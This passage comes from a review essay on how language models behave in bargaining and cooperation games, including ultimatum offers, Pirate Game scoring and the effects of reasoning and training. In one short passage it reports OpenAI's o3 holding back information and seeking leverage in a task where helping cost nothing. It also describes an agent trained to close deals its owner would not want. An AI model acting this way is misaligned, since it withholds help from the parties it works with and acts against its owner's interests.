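Araujo and Uhlig also estimated how much of the available payoff each proposer lost through its choice of offer. They assumed that responders refuse any offer below a cutoff. For human responders they set the cutoff at 25 per cent of the sum, and for AI responders they used the average minimum that the same model had stated in the same circumstances. With $10 to divide and a 25 per cent cutoff, a proposer can keep at most $7.50. It loses a third of that $7.50 if it offers $5, and all of it if it offers $1, because the responder refuses.

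By this measure, every model gave up a large share of the payoff in some conditions. The larger Llama lost 96 per cent when it played against another AI on its own behalf, because it gave nearly everything away. DeepSeek's model lost 100 per cent when it advised a person facing an AI. It recommended offering a tenth, but a copy of it would have refused that offer, because its own stated minimum in that situation fell from about 27 per cent of $10 to about 13 per cent of $10,000.

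More surprisingly, GPT-5 mini forwent 96 per cent when it advised a person facing an AI, but only 8 per cent when it played another AI for itself, even though its offers as an adviser were closer to the equilibrium. Those offers averaged around 1 per cent, and the assumed cutoff was about 0.8 per cent. In the calculation, a proposer whose offer falls below the cutoff gets nothing. If the cutoff for $1,000 is $8, a proposer that offers $9 keeps $991, while one that offers $7 gets nothing.

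The cutoff is also an average. If nine copies of a model would accept anything and the tenth accepts only 8 per cent or more, the average minimum is 0.8 per cent. The calculation then treats an offer of 0.5 per cent as a certain refusal, although nine of the ten copies would take it. The 96 per cent figure is therefore poor evidence that GPT-5 mini would do badly against copies of itself. It does show that an equilibrium offer leaves little margin for error, as does the textbook proposal in the Pirate Game, which fails if a single paid voter makes a mistake.

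GPT-5 mini also gave up about 92 per cent when it advised a person facing another person. Here the problem is probably real, because the model recommended offers of around 4 per cent, which many people would refuse.

But the 25 per cent cutoff is too simple for judging the more generous models. At the human acceptance rates Yudkowsky cites, $5 is the most profitable whole-dollar offer when dividing $10. Araujo and Uhlig count this offer as giving up a third of the payoff because they assume that people reliably accept $2.50. A model that offers people half could therefore be maximising its expected payoff.

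The results for AIs playing each other give some support to the view that rationality allows several divisions. GPT-5 mini and Mistral gave up the least in that condition, at 8 and 11 per cent. GPT-5 mini offers little and would accept almost anything, while Mistral offers roughly half and demands nearly half. Each is therefore close to the best reply to a copy of itself, though the two arrive at very different splits. Mistral's equal split depends on a threat to refuse low offers, which subgame perfection rules out, but it is roughly a Nash equilibrium. Mistral's answers varied a good deal, so real pairs would fail to agree more often than the average cutoff implies. The other four models gave up between 28 and 96 per cent, so their offers fit their own stated minimums much less well.

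### The reasons models gave

Araujo and Uhlig sort the responses into three patterns. In "Spock mode", named after the strictly logical character in *Star Trek*, a model keeps nearly everything when it proposes and accepts very small shares when it responds. In "human mode" it proposes a nearly equal split and appeals to fairness. In "altruistic mode" it gives away well over half. A single model could show all three, depending on the stake and the players.

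The explanations for the low offers usually used backward induction correctly. GPT-5 mini's explanation, for instance, was that a rational responder accepts anything above zero, so the best offer was 1 per cent.

The explanations for the most generous offers also mention fairness, but mostly as a way to avoid refusal. In one run, Mistral recommended that a person facing an AI keep $1 and give away $9, to make a payoff above zero as likely as possible. If that was the real reason, "altruistic" is the wrong word, because the offer was meant to benefit the person making it and Mistral had badly overestimated how much the responder would demand. The minimum Mistral stated as a responder averaged 47 per cent, so even an offer to a copy of itself did not need to be so high.

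Some explanations used game theory loosely. A few cited tit-for-tat, a strategy for repeated games, in a game played only once. Others described a very generous split as a Nash equilibrium, which Araujo and Uhlig list among the errors. Such a split can technically be an equilibrium outcome, as any split can, but that is no reason to choose it.

Araujo and Uhlig suspect that alignment training makes the models too generous. This is plausible, but they didn't compare any model before and after that training. They also warn that the reason a model gives for an offer may not be what produced it.

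### Generosity and fear of refusal

Comparing the dictator and ultimatum games can separate generosity from fear of refusal in models, as it does in people. Suppose a proposer prefers to give away $2 out of $10, and does so in the dictator game. In the ultimatum game, it might offer more to reduce the risk of refusal, but it has no reason to offer less. An offer of $1 would be more likely to be refused, and even if accepted, it would produce a split the proposer likes less.

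Polachek and colleagues had ten models play both games. They used the instructions and stakes from Andersen and colleagues' experiment in Indian villages, and added a stake of 200,000 rupees, ten times the original maximum. They queried each model 150 times in each condition.

| Proposer | Average ultimatum offer | Offered more than in the dictator game? |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 45% | Yes |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 38% | Yes |
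| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 37% | No |
| GPT-4o | 34% | No |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 28% | Yes, except at the highest stake |
| GPT-4 | 23% | No |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 20% | Yes |
| Villagers | 19% | Not tested |
| Kimi K1.5 | 6% | No |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 4% | Yes |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 2% | No |

The five models that did not offer more in the ultimatum game generally gave more as dictators. A selfish proposer that was certain of acceptance could offer the same in both games, but it would have no reason to give more as a dictator. Neither would a generous proposer that cares only about how the money ends up. Polachek and colleagues conclude that these models failed to distinguish a game in which the responder can refuse from one in which it can't.

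The wording could also explain part of this result. The ultimatum instructions explain at length that a responder who wants money should accept any positive offer, so the proposer should offer the minimum. The dictator instructions have only a short version of this advice. A model that tends to follow suggestions in its prompt might give less in the ultimatum game because the advice there is longer and more forceful. A cleaner test would leave the advice out of both games.

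The instructions also began by telling the model to respond as if it were human, so the offers partly reflect how well the models imitate people. GPT-5.1 offered 45 per cent, more than twice what the villagers offered after reading the same advice to offer little. Its offers look more like the familiar result from student experiments than a response to these instructions.

DeepSeek-R1 (the full model, not the much smaller one that Araujo and Uhlig ran) came closest to the selfish equilibrium across the two games. As a dictator it almost always gave nothing, and in the ultimatum game its most common offer was one rupee, though it sometimes offered much more after considering the risk of refusal. In one run with 20 rupees at stake, it first reasoned that one rupee should be enough for a rational responder. It then wrote, "I remember from studies that people don't always act purely rationally",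 and considered offering 30 to 40 per cent.

Araujo and Uhlig judged from the reasons their models gave that the models hardly ever copied answers from the experimental literature. DeepSeek-R1's reasoning shows that a model can use the literature without simply copying it. Published results show how people are likely to respond, so a payoff-maximising proposer should take them into account when facing a person, but they would be a bad guide to how a responder like GPT-5 mini would behave.

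Stakes also had a less regular effect in this experiment. Only Gemini 1.5 Pro offered a steadily smaller share as the sum increased. The shares offered by GPT-3.5, Kimi K1.5 and Opus 4.1 rose and fell sharply, which fits neither the selfish equilibrium nor the villagers' behaviour.

### Scoring ten pirates

The ultimatum game is a weak test of calculation, so the Pirate Game is a useful complement. *Competing Large Language Models in Multi-Agent Gaming Environments* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2025) includes it in GAMA-Bench, the set of eight games on which GPT-3.5 scored 80.6. Ten copies of one model play the pirates, with 100 coins to divide.

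Proposals and votes are each worth 50 of the 100 points. For each proposal, the researchers compare every pirate's share with the textbook division and add up the differences. The largest possible total is 200, twice the number of coins. They average the totals over all proposals and deduct points in proportion. For votes, they calculate the percentage that follow their rule about when to accept, but that rule is wrong for the pirate next in line to propose.

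In the run that scored 80.6, the first pirate proposed keeping all 100 coins. The textbook answer is to keep 96 and give one each to four others, so the total difference was 8. The other nine pirates rejected the proposal and threw the proposer overboard. The second pirate proposed keeping 99 and giving one away, a difference of 6, and was also thrown overboard. The third proposed keeping 50, giving 44 to the most junior pirate and giving one each to the rest. This differed from the textbook answer by 94, and everyone accepted it.

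Taken alone, the first proposal would have earned 48 of the 50 points and the third 26.5, even though the first pirate got no gold and died, while the third lived and kept 50 coins. The scoring measures how close the numbers are to the textbook's, so a small numerical error loses few points even if it gets the pirate killed.

Suppose that in a crew of ten pirates, every proposer asks for all the gold and the others vote against any proposal that gives them nothing. The first eight proposers go overboard, and the ninth takes everything with the casting vote. The votes all follow the rule and earn 50 points. The proposals differ from the textbook ones by 4.4 coins on average and earn 48.9. The crew would therefore score 98.9, which is higher than any model's average, despite losing eight members.

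The prompt is also ambiguous about the voting rule. Huang and colleagues intend a proposal to pass with half of the votes, but the prompt says it passes if "the majority" accepts. A model that reads this as more than half is solving a game with a different answer.

The scores are therefore hard to interpret, and they are also old, since the 13 models date from 2023 and 2024. Gemini 1.5 Pro had the highest average over five runs, 87.9, followed by Qwen2 72B at 86.1 and GPT-4 Turbo at 85.4. Gemini 1.0 Pro had the lowest, 57.4. Meta's smallest Llama 3.1 model averaged 78.3, while its largest, about 50 times the size, averaged 65.6. When the researchers had GPT-4 reword the prompt, GPT-3.5's score ranged from 53.7 to 87.9 across five versions.

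### Calculation or recall

Stewart published his solution to the pirate puzzle in 1999, and many websites have repeated the puzzle since, so a model could give the right proposal either by working backward from the last two pirates or by repeating an answer it had read.

Huang and colleagues tried to check for this by changing the number of coins. The table gives their results for three models and the points that the first pirate's proposal would lose if the pirate asked for everything.

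| Coins | Points lost, out of 50 | GPT-3.5 | Llama 3.1 70B | Gemini 1.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 50 | 73.8 | 71.1 | 79.2 |
| 5 | 40 | 47.1 | 70.2 | 85.3 |
| 100 | 2 | 80.6 | 42.8 | 92.2 |
| 400 | 0.5 | 83.6 | 48.0 | 98.6 |

Gemini scores higher with more coins, but the scoring also penalizes the same greedy proposal less when there are more coins. Llama scores lower with more coins, perhaps because it made a different kind of mistake. More importantly, the solution follows the same pattern in all four cases, with one coin for every second pirate and the rest for the proposer. A model that has memorized this pattern only needs to subtract four from the number of coins to get the proposer's share.

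The same problem affects *The Perfectly Logical Pirates* (2026), a solution that GPT-6 Astra Pro, a version of OpenAI's flagship model, wrote in September for 100 pirates and 10,000 coins. The first pirate keeps 9,951 coins and gives one each to pirates 3, 5, 7 and so on up to 99. The answer is correct, and the model explains it by backward induction, but it is the published pattern on a larger scale. The puzzle also specifies that the other pirates are perfectly logical, whereas an agent playing the game would have to judge whether they are.

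A better test would change a rule in a way that changes the correct division. For example, if indifferent pirates vote yes, the first of five pirates can keep all 100 coins. A model that still keeps 98 is probably reciting the standard answer. No published experiment seems to have tried this with language models in the Pirate Game.

Results from other puzzles suggest it would be worth doing. *Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks* (2025) took well-known puzzles and changed a few words in each to make the answer obvious. The leading models of the time did well on the difficult originals and poorly on the easy versions, though a model that had learned to reason through the originals should have found the easy versions easier. To find out why the models failed, the researchers also moved some of the easy puzzles to a new setting with the same logic. Models have improved a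 great deal since then, so these results are a reason to test new ones but only weak evidence of how they would do.

### Assigned personas

So far the models have mostly played without an assigned role, but anyone who deploys an agent is likely to give it one. Araujo and Uhlig report that Kitadai and colleagues found that personas with an age, a gender and a personality helped models match the results of ultimatum experiments with humans.

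In *Modeling Earth-Scale Human-Like Societies with One Billion Agents*, Guan, He and colleagues (2025) built personas from real people's answers to the World Values Survey, an international survey of attitudes and living conditions. In a single ultimatum game, agents with these personas offered 41 per cent on average, close to the usual human average, and often refused low offers, much as people do. This average doesn't show whether the personas also reproduce the large differences in offers between societies.

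In a further treatment, Polachek and colleagues repeated the instruction to respond as if human just before the model made its offer. This raised offers in seven of the ten models, many of which already offered more than the villagers in the original experiment had. They interpret the increase as sensitivity to wording, since it didn't bring the models closer to the villagers. Telling a model that it already had 493 rupees lowered offers in nine of the ten, although prior wealth should make no difference to a selfish player and had made no significant difference to the villagers.

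Personas had no clear effect in the Pirate Game. GPT-3.5 scored 80.6 as a cooperative assistant, 74.7 as a selfish one and 59.5 as a mathematician. But its scores in five repetitions with no persona also ranged from 59.5 to 80.6, so these differences could easily be due to chance.

Rational-agent theory makes its clearest prediction when a model's only instruction is to make as much money as it can. Neither of the two large ultimatum experiments tested this, so their results are stronger evidence against the claim that models are selfish by default than against the claim that an owner can make them selfish.

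### The newest models

No published figures seem to exist for what the strongest models of late 2026, including GPT-6 Astra, offer or accept in a one-shot ultimatum game. The nearest results are for slightly older models. *M3-BENCH* (2026) includes an ultimatum task and scores behaviour out of 100. At the first of its four levels, GPT-5.1 scored 95, Claude Opus 4.5 scored 91, Gemini 3 Pro scored 89 and people scored 93. A simple program that always takes the uncooperative option scored 44, so a high score can't mean that a model plays the selfish equilibrium.

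## Whether stronger reasoning and further training bring agents closer to the equilibrium

Most language models do not play the selfish equilibrium of the ultimatum game. This would matter less if each generation came closer to it, because perfect rationality would then describe the behavior that AI agents are approaching. To test whether they are getting closer, researchers have compared successive models, let models reason at greater length, and trained them to earn more.

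### Cooperation across 25 models

In *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, Affonso (2026) tested 25 models from seven developers on 38 games. Most games lasted ten rounds, and the prompts stated the number of rounds and listed every earlier move. Ten of the games measured cooperation. In his standard prisoner's dilemma, each player gets 3 points if both cooperate and 1 point if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other gets 0. In any single round, defecting earns more whatever the other player does. Two perfectly rational players therefore defect in the tenth round. That leaves no future cooperation to protect in the ninth, so they defect then too, and the same reasoning applies to each earlier round.

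The models cooperated from 1.5 per cent of the time (GPT-5 Nano) to 71.5 per cent (Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6). People cooperate about 37 per cent of the time when they play a prisoner's dilemma once. Other scores varied much less, with coordination ranging from 0.62 to 0.85 and strategic depth, which includes guessing what others will guess, from 0.54 to 0.90. Affonso concludes that models have similar strategic competence but differ in how cooperative they are.

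But models can have similar scores without playing the equilibrium, and Affonso gives the wrong equilibrium for one of the five games of strategic depth. In this game, two players each request between $11 and $20. Both would get what they requested if the total were $20 or less, but two requests of at least $11 always exceed that. Otherwise, only the player with the lower request gets paid, and players who request the same amount split it. Affonso gives the equilibrium as $15 each, but a player who expects the other to request $15 does better by requesting $14, because they get the full $14 instead of half of $15. Each player has a reason to undercut the other until both request $11, which is the correct equilibrium.

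If greater capability drew models towards the equilibrium, cooperation should fall in every developer's line of models.

| Line of models | Cooperation rate, from oldest to newest |
|---|---|
| OpenAI, Mini | GPT-4o 50.3%, GPT-4.1 38.5%, GPT-5 6.3% |
| OpenAI, Nano | GPT-4.1 15.1%, GPT-5 1.5% |
| OpenAI, larger models | GPT-4.1 53.7%, GPT-5.3 23.0%, GPT-5.4 48.4% |
| Google, Flash | Gemini 2.0 8.3%, Gemini 2.5 28.5%, Gemini 3 56.8% |
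| Google, Pro | Gemini 3 56.2%, Gemini 3.1 35.7% |

OpenAI's small models became far less cooperative, while Google's Flash models became far more so. Affonso reports that OpenAI's cooperation rate fell from 50.3 to 1.5 per cent. That compares a Mini model with a smaller Nano, but the rate still fell to 6.3 per cent among the Mini models alone. The larger models don't continue either trend. GPT-5.4 cooperated about twice as often as GPT-5.3, and Gemini 3.1 Pro cooperated much less often than Gemini 3 Pro. The figures for the larger models are also less certain, because these models played each game only once against each opponent, and the opponents were all simple programs with fixed strategies. Overall, a model's developer was a better predictor of its cooperation than its size, its generation or whether it was a reasoning model. These differences look more like the result of training choices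 than of a shared tendency to move towards the equilibrium.

### The last round

A model that cooperates early may do so only because the other player might cooperate in return. In the last round the other player can no longer respond, so cooperating then is better evidence that something besides its own points affects the model's choices. People cooperate about 10 to 20 per cent of the time in the last round of such games.

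| Model | Round 1 | Round 9 | Round 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100% | 55.6% | 56.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 100% | 60.9% | 32.2% |
| GPT-4.1 | 89.7% | 47.1% | 1.5% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 86.9% | 54.1% | 0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 62.5% | 30.4% | 0% |
| GPT-5 Nano | 2.4% | 1.3% | 0.5% |

Only GPT-5 Nano stayed close to the equilibrium from beginning to end, and it lost points by doing so. One of the fixed opponents was tit-for-tat, which cooperates in the first round and then copies the other player's last move. Over ten rounds of the standard prisoner's dilemma, a player who always defects against tit-for-tat gets 5 points once and 1 point nine times, for a total of 14. A player who cooperates for nine rounds and defects in the tenth gets 32, the highest possible score against tit-for-tat. Gemini 3 Pro's average play resembles this second strategy. It is further from the equilibrium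 than GPT-5 Nano's, but it is better for a selfish player facing an opponent who returns cooperation. Backward induction justifies defecting from the start only if it is common knowledge that both players are rational, and this condition does not hold against a tit-for-tat program.

*Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (2026) describes a similar last-round switch. One agent, the "king", shared a resource with other agents, the "peasants", and took about $15 a round until round 12, the last, when it took about $75. Its written reasoning also shifted from the long-term health of the resource to that round's payoff.

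Opus 4.6 gave up points in the last round, although it had nothing to gain from doing so. Affonso suggests that Anthropic's training led these models to value cooperation for its own sake, and the models did mention fairness and mutual benefit in their reasoning. He concedes that they may not have applied backward induction. The training explanation fits Sonnet 4.5 less well, because that model also comes from Anthropic but its cooperation almost halved in the last round.

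Another problem with reading the last-round figures as distance from the equilibrium is that they pool all ten cooperation games, and selfish players would not choose zero cooperation in every one. In the commons game, each player takes up to 50 units from a stock of 100, and everyone gets nothing if the total exceeds 70. With two players, any pair of amounts that adds up to exactly 70 is an equilibrium, so a player may take less than 50 for entirely selfish reasons.

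### From cooperating to dividing

The commons game is really a division game, but most cooperation games test something different from the ultimatum game. Two players who cooperate in a prisoner's dilemma raise their combined score, whereas a generous offer in the ultimatum game doesn't add to the amount being divided, although it may prevent a refusal. A tough negotiator can want both the largest possible total and the largest possible share of it without contradiction.

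Affonso's results suggest that how often a model cooperates is largely separate from how much it demands in bargaining. When models played each other in bargaining games, they demanded between 32 and 51 per cent of the total, and those that cooperated more did not demand less. So GPT-5 Nano's near-total refusal to cooperate is weak evidence that it would offer $1 out of $10.

The Anthropic models appear to be generous in both kinds of game. In the ultimatum game, they offered 40 to 50 per cent. In the Nash demand game, where two players each name a share and get it only if the shares add up to no more than the whole, they asked for 32 to 41 per cent. Two such models playing each other would leave between 18 and 36 per cent of the money unclaimed. Any two positive demands that add up to the whole sum are an equilibrium of this game. An equal split is therefore an equilibrium, and these models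 would have to ask for more to reach it.

### More reasoning before an answer

Comparisons between model generations combine the effects of many training changes. Li and Shirado (2025), in *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models*, tried to isolate the effect of reasoning, starting with one model, GPT-4o, in one public goods game. Four players each have 100 points and either keep them or put them into a pool, which the experimenters double and divide equally among all four. Contributing 100 points returns 50 to each player, so the contributor loses 50 points while the group gains 100.

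GPT-4o contributed in 96 per cent of trials when it answered at once, but in only 33 per cent when it had to write out 15 steps of reasoning first. Asking it to reflect on its first answer and respond again also cut contributions by more than half. The effect of reflection is weaker evidence than it looks, because nearly every first answer was to contribute, and even switching answers at random would have lowered the rate.

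In one trial with longer reasoning, the last of the five steps was to consider uncertainty and "ensure self-interest", although the prompt set no goal. Reasoning about a choice requires some objective, and when a prompt mentions only points, getting more of them is the obvious one. More reasoning may therefore have made GPT-4o selfish by leading it to adopt a goal. Better calculation seems a less likely explanation, because the arithmetic takes only one line.

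Li and Shirado then compared four models with reasoning counterparts from the same developers, with 100 trials of each game.

| Without / with reasoning | Share given as dictator | Contributed to the public good | Minimum acceptable share |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o / o1 | 50% / 42% | 96% / 20% | 10% / 7% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash / Flash Thinking | 47% / 30% | 100% / 2% | 9% / 8% |
| DeepSeek-V3 / R1 | 49% / 28% | 23% / 0% | 10% / 22% |
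| Claude 3.7 Sonnet / with extended thinking | 41% / 32% | 99% / 93% | Higher with reasoning |

Reasoning consistently reduced giving, but these models still gave 28 to 42 per cent, well above the equilibrium, in which a selfish dictator gives nothing. Reasoning moved them from giving more than people usually do towards giving about as much.

Responders did not consistently move towards the equilibrium. The minimum offer they would accept was slightly lower for OpenAI's and Google's reasoning models than for their non-reasoning counterparts, but it was higher for Claude's and more than twice as high for DeepSeek's. If stronger reasoning led models to treat any positive offer as better than nothing, all four minimums should have fallen.

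Claude provides the cleanest comparison because it is one model with reasoning switched on or off, whereas o1 and GPT-4o are separate models that may differ in other ways. With reasoning on, Claude still contributed to the public good in 93 per cent of trials. Instructions can matter more than reasoning. DeepSeek-R1 gave away 28 per cent as a dictator in this experiment but almost nothing in the experiment by Polachek and colleagues, where the instructions advised keeping the money.

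### Groups of reasoning models

Li and Shirado also had groups of four agents play the public goods game for ten rounds, without telling them how many rounds there would be. Groups made up entirely of GPT-4o earned 3,932 points on average, and groups of o1 earned 740. In mixed groups, though, o1 earned more than GPT-4o because it kept its points while GPT-4o contributed. Competition between agents therefore favours selfishness only if owners compare agents within the same group, since comparing whole groups would lead them to choose GPT-4o.

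*Corrupted by Reasoning* (Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues, 2025) used a game with more ways to respond to free-riders. Seven copies of a model each got 20 tokens a round for 15 rounds. Each copy joined either a group whose members could reward and punish one another or a group whose members could not, then decided how much to contribute to its group's pool. Each pool was multiplied by 1.6 and divided equally among the group's members. If all seven were in one group, a contributed token returned about 0.23 of a token to its owner, so a selfish player had reason to contribute nothing unless rewards or punishments made contributing more profitable.

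| Model | Average contribution out of 20 |
|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 18.7 |
| GPT-4o Mini | 14.9 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 14.3 |
| GPT-4o | 13.7 |
| o3-mini, high reasoning effort | 12.6 |
| o3-mini, medium | 11.1 |
| o3-mini, low | 9.3 |
| o1-preview | 9.2 |
| o1-mini | 5.4 |

All the reasoning models contributed less than all the non-reasoning models, and o1-mini's explanations openly recommended free-riding to maximise its own payoff. Both results fit the idea that reasoning leads to selfishness. But within a single model, o3-mini, contributions rose with each increase in reasoning effort. The result for its highest setting comes from a single run, so the increase from 9.3 to 11.1 between the lower two settings is the firmer part of the trend. The figure for o1-preview also comes from a single run.

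Stronger reasoning didn't bring o3-mini to the selfish equilibrium or earn it a good income. At its highest setting, it contributed more but earned only 37 tokens a round, less than the 40 that everyone gets if nobody contributes. Punishment must account for the loss, because a reward costs one token and gives one, leaving the total unchanged, while a punishment costs one token and destroys three more. The experimenters also reshuffled the players' labels every round, so a punisher had little prospect of gaining from a tough reputation.

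The link between reasoning and selfishness is even weaker in newer models. In Affonso's data, Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated 39.8 per cent of the time without extended reasoning and 39.3 per cent with it. For Gemini 2.5 Flash the figures were 28.5 and 26.5 per cent, and DeepSeek-R1 cooperated somewhat more than DeepSeek-V3. Reasoning raised scores for strategic depth in all three pairs, but it doesn't seem to have made the models much more selfish.

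Reasoning also makes some models more responsive to whom they are playing. In *Reputation, Strategy, and Emotion Effects on Generative AI Cooperation* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3 and GPT-5.2 cooperated 91 per cent of the time with generous partners and 18 per cent with extortionate ones. *SODE* (2026) reports the same pattern for small reasoning models, though it was strong in Qwen3-8B and nearly absent in Olmo. In the first paper, Gemini 3 always cooperated in the last round with partners of good reputation, whereas Gemini 3 Pro never did in Affonso's games. Last-round defection can thus depend on the information a model has about its partner.

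Defecting against an extortionate player resembles refusing a low offer in the ultimatum game. In the standard theory, an extortionate player cooperates just often enough that the other side gains a little by cooperating, and keeps most of the benefit. If such an opponent will not change, a selfish player does best over a long game by cooperating, just as a selfish responder does best by accepting $1. Reasoning models that mostly defect are turning down a small gain, as people do in the ultimatum game. This may be punishment for unfairness, or a failure to work out that cooperating would earn more.

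Reasoning can also make a model tougher than its payoffs require. *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (2026) studied agents that could help one another without losing anything themselves, so a selfish agent would have no reason to refuse. OpenAI's o3 nevertheless held back information and wrote about leverage and its bargaining position, though the task involved no market or money. Bargaining when there is nothing to bargain over also departs from the equilibrium. Li and Shirado speculate that some reasoning techniques carry over a competitive outlook from poker, where one player's gain is another's loss.

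### Training an agent to earn more

The most direct way to move agents toward the equilibrium is to reward them in training for the money they make. Bergemann, Ghili and colleagues (2026) tried this in *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information*, using two sizes of Qwen3, an open model from Alibaba. A buyer and a seller negotiate over one item, and each has a price limit that the other doesn't know. If the seller will take no less than $60 and the buyer will pay no more than $100, a deal creates a surplus of $40, and a price of $90 gives the seller three quarters of it.

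The researchers first trained the models to imitate negotiations generated by self-play. This roughly doubled the models' share of the surplus when they reached a deal, but they reached fewer deals. Holding out is worthwhile as long as the agent loses less than half of its deals, assuming the lost deals were worth as much as the rest.

The second stage was reinforcement learning, in which a model tries different moves and training strengthens those that earn a higher reward. The models trained against a single, fixed frontier model. The number of deals recovered, but the models lost some of the surplus they had learned to capture. Bergemann and colleagues attribute this to the reward, which didn't distinguish between sensibly walking away and accepting a deal at a loss. An agent trained on such a reward learns to close deals, including some its owner would not want.

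The paper proposes fixing this fault with an explicit penalty for loss-making deals. Even with a better reward, the agent would still learn to do well against one particular opponent. If that opponent refuses low offers, the agent should learn to make higher ones. The same applies to agents that Green and Plunkett trained on records of haggling on eBay. Bergemann and colleagues recount that these agents did better than human buyers by opening more aggressively and bargaining for longer. The agents learned what works on eBay's sellers, which need not be an equilibrium strategy.

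*Beating the Pool, Not the Game* (2026) describes a bargaining agent that estimates the lowest share each opponent will accept. In replays of earlier games, a version that ignored the opponent and followed only the equilibrium failed to reach a deal in 30 to 34 per cent of games, compared with at most 0.15 per cent for the finished agent. Many of the replays relied on the agent's own model of how its opponents would have responded, so the exact gap is uncertain. But it is so large that a developer who wanted to win would be unlikely to choose the equilibrium version.

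### Training an agent to have particular preferences

A developer can also train a model on examples of what an agent with certain preferences would do, instead of rewarding results. In *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences*, Lu, Dhanda and colleagues (2026) solved simple games for two kinds of player and fine-tuned a separate copy of GPT-4o on each set of answers and the reasoning behind them. One copy learned to play as the selfish *homo economicus*, and the other as *homo moralis*, who also considers what it would earn if everyone acted as it does.

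For example, a moral agent that gives this second consideration 60 per cent of the weight will cooperate with a cooperator in Affonso's standard prisoner's dilemma. It values cooperating at 3, because it gets 3 points both in the actual game and if everyone cooperated. It values defecting at 2.6, which is 40 per cent of the 5 points it would actually get plus 60 per cent of the 1 point it would get if everyone defected.

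Both copies became more consistent than the original GPT-4o in the prisoner's dilemma, the ultimatum game and a game of trust. This is a modest result, because the training data came from similar games. Lu and colleagues ran a harder test in a repeated market with two sellers, comparing prices with the Nash equilibrium of a single round.

| Agent | Prompt that encourages collusion | Prompt that encourages competition |
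|---|---|---|
| Original GPT-4o | Near the monopoly price | Slightly above Nash |
| Selfish version | Moderately above Nash | At Nash |
| Moral version | Least above Nash | Well below Nash |

The selfish version reached the single-round equilibrium in an unfamiliar game, but only when the prompt encouraged competition. This result is some of the best support for the view that designers can make agents behave as rational-agent theory predicts. The higher prices it set under the other prompt may also have been rational, because selfish sellers who expect to meet again can sustain high prices by threatening to undercut each other. Still, perfect rationality doesn't explain why a change of wording should move an agent from one outcome to the other.

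The moral version is just as important for prediction, because the same method, applied to the same model, produced an agent whose behavior the equilibrium for selfish players would misdescribe. Further training can bring agents closer to that equilibrium if developers want it to, but training doesn't inherently move agents toward or away from it.

### Why learning can stop at an equal split

Even if developers do want selfish agents and train them only on the money they earn, the agents may end up far from the subgame-perfect equilibrium. Gale, Binmore and Samuelson (1995), in *Learning to be imperfect*, explained why this can happen in the ultimatum game, and a simple version of the game shows how the argument works.

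If proposers can offer either $5 or $1 out of $10, and every responder accepts $5 but half refuse $1, then offering $1 earns a proposer $4.50 on average and offering $5 earns $5. Proposers therefore learn to offer $5, and responders then hardly ever see a low offer. If one offer in a hundred is $1, a responder who refuses such offers loses an average of one cent per game and has almost nothing to learn from.

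If players also experiment occasionally, a responder who tries a new rule picks at random between accepting and refusing $1. This pushes the share of refusers back towards half, and a loss of one cent per game may be too small to counteract it. Low offers earn proposers more than $5 offers only when fewer than four in nine responders refuse them. As long as the share of refusers stays above that, proposers keep offering $5, and the population remains at an outcome that is a Nash equilibrium but not subgame-perfect.

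The argument fails if proposers experiment so much that responders often face low offers. Gale and colleagues argue that responders' behaviour is more likely to be the noisier of the two, because proposers have much more to lose from a mistake. In the example, a proposer who wrongly offers $1 loses 50 cents on average, while a responder who wrongly refuses it loses one cent, averaged over all games.

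Akdeniz and van Veelen, in *Evolution and the ultimatum game*, object that the result comes mainly from bias in the random changes. The objection also applies to the example, which assumed that half of all experiments would produce a refuser. If only three in ten experiments did, the share of refusers would drift down to 30 per cent or less. A $1 offer would then earn at least $6.30 on average, so proposers would switch to it and responders would soon learn to accept. *Replicator dynamics with mutations for games with a continuous strategy space* describes the same sensitivity to random changes in other models. When everyone plays one strategy and newcomers test alternatives one at a time, the population reaches the selfish solution, but a steady supply of random changes can keep it far from that solution.

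The objection is sound as a point about the theory, but for language models it may strengthen the conclusion. A model in training experiments with the moves it already tends to produce, so its experiments are biased. A model that learned from human writing may refuse offers fairly often, in which case the bias would favour equal splits. A model like GPT-5 mini, which stated a minimum acceptable offer of almost zero, would start with the opposite bias and probably learn to make and accept low offers.

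Ordinary learning programs can also fail to reach subgame-perfect play. *Game Manipulators* (2023) reports simulations in which one player could offer the other a binding contract before a game. It tested two learning processes, one of which gradually puts more weight on whatever has earned more. Under both, the other player learned to decline the contract, although accepting was the subgame-perfect choice and would have earned that player more. *A brief review of evolutionary game dynamics in the reinforcement learning paradigm* (2026) covers Q-learning agents, which keep a running estimate of what each move earns. In the ultimatum game, these agents reached fairer splits than agents that copied their more successful neighbours, especially when they gave weight to past experience and future rewards. When two agents take turns as proposer, an agent that values future rewards can have a selfish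 reason to refuse a low offer.

### Self-play

Much of the optimism about training comes from games in which programs improved by playing copies of themselves. Two-player poker is a favourable case because one player's loss is the other's gain and every equilibrium has the same value. An agent that finds any equilibrium will get at least that value, on average, against every opponent.

In division games, copies of an agent may settle on equal splits or on nine-to-one splits, and neither habit prepares them for an opponent that learned the other. The board game Diplomacy poses a similar difficulty because its seven players have to form alliances that nobody can enforce, and these alliances depend on what the players expect of one another. Bergemann and colleagues recount that a team at Meta reached the level of human players in 2022 by combining a language model with a planning module that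 proposed joint actions. This was a major advance in negotiation by AI, but playing as well as people is not the same as finding an equilibrium.

Designers who want self-play to reach the selfish equilibrium could give responders more practice with low offers. If they made a fifth of all proposers offer $1 regardless of the results, refusing those offers would cost a responder an average of 20 cents per game instead of one cent, which would give responders a much stronger reason to learn to accept. A market of separately owned agents has no one to arrange this, and each owner would lose money by making offers that half of the responders refuse.

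## Bargaining over several rounds, with private information and in markets

In most of the games so far, a responder who refused an offer ended up with nothing. In ordinary bargaining, the responder can usually make a counter-offer, and someone who expects to get $4 that way will turn down $1 even if they are purely selfish. The equilibrium then depends on how much each side loses by waiting, and often on what each side knows about the other.

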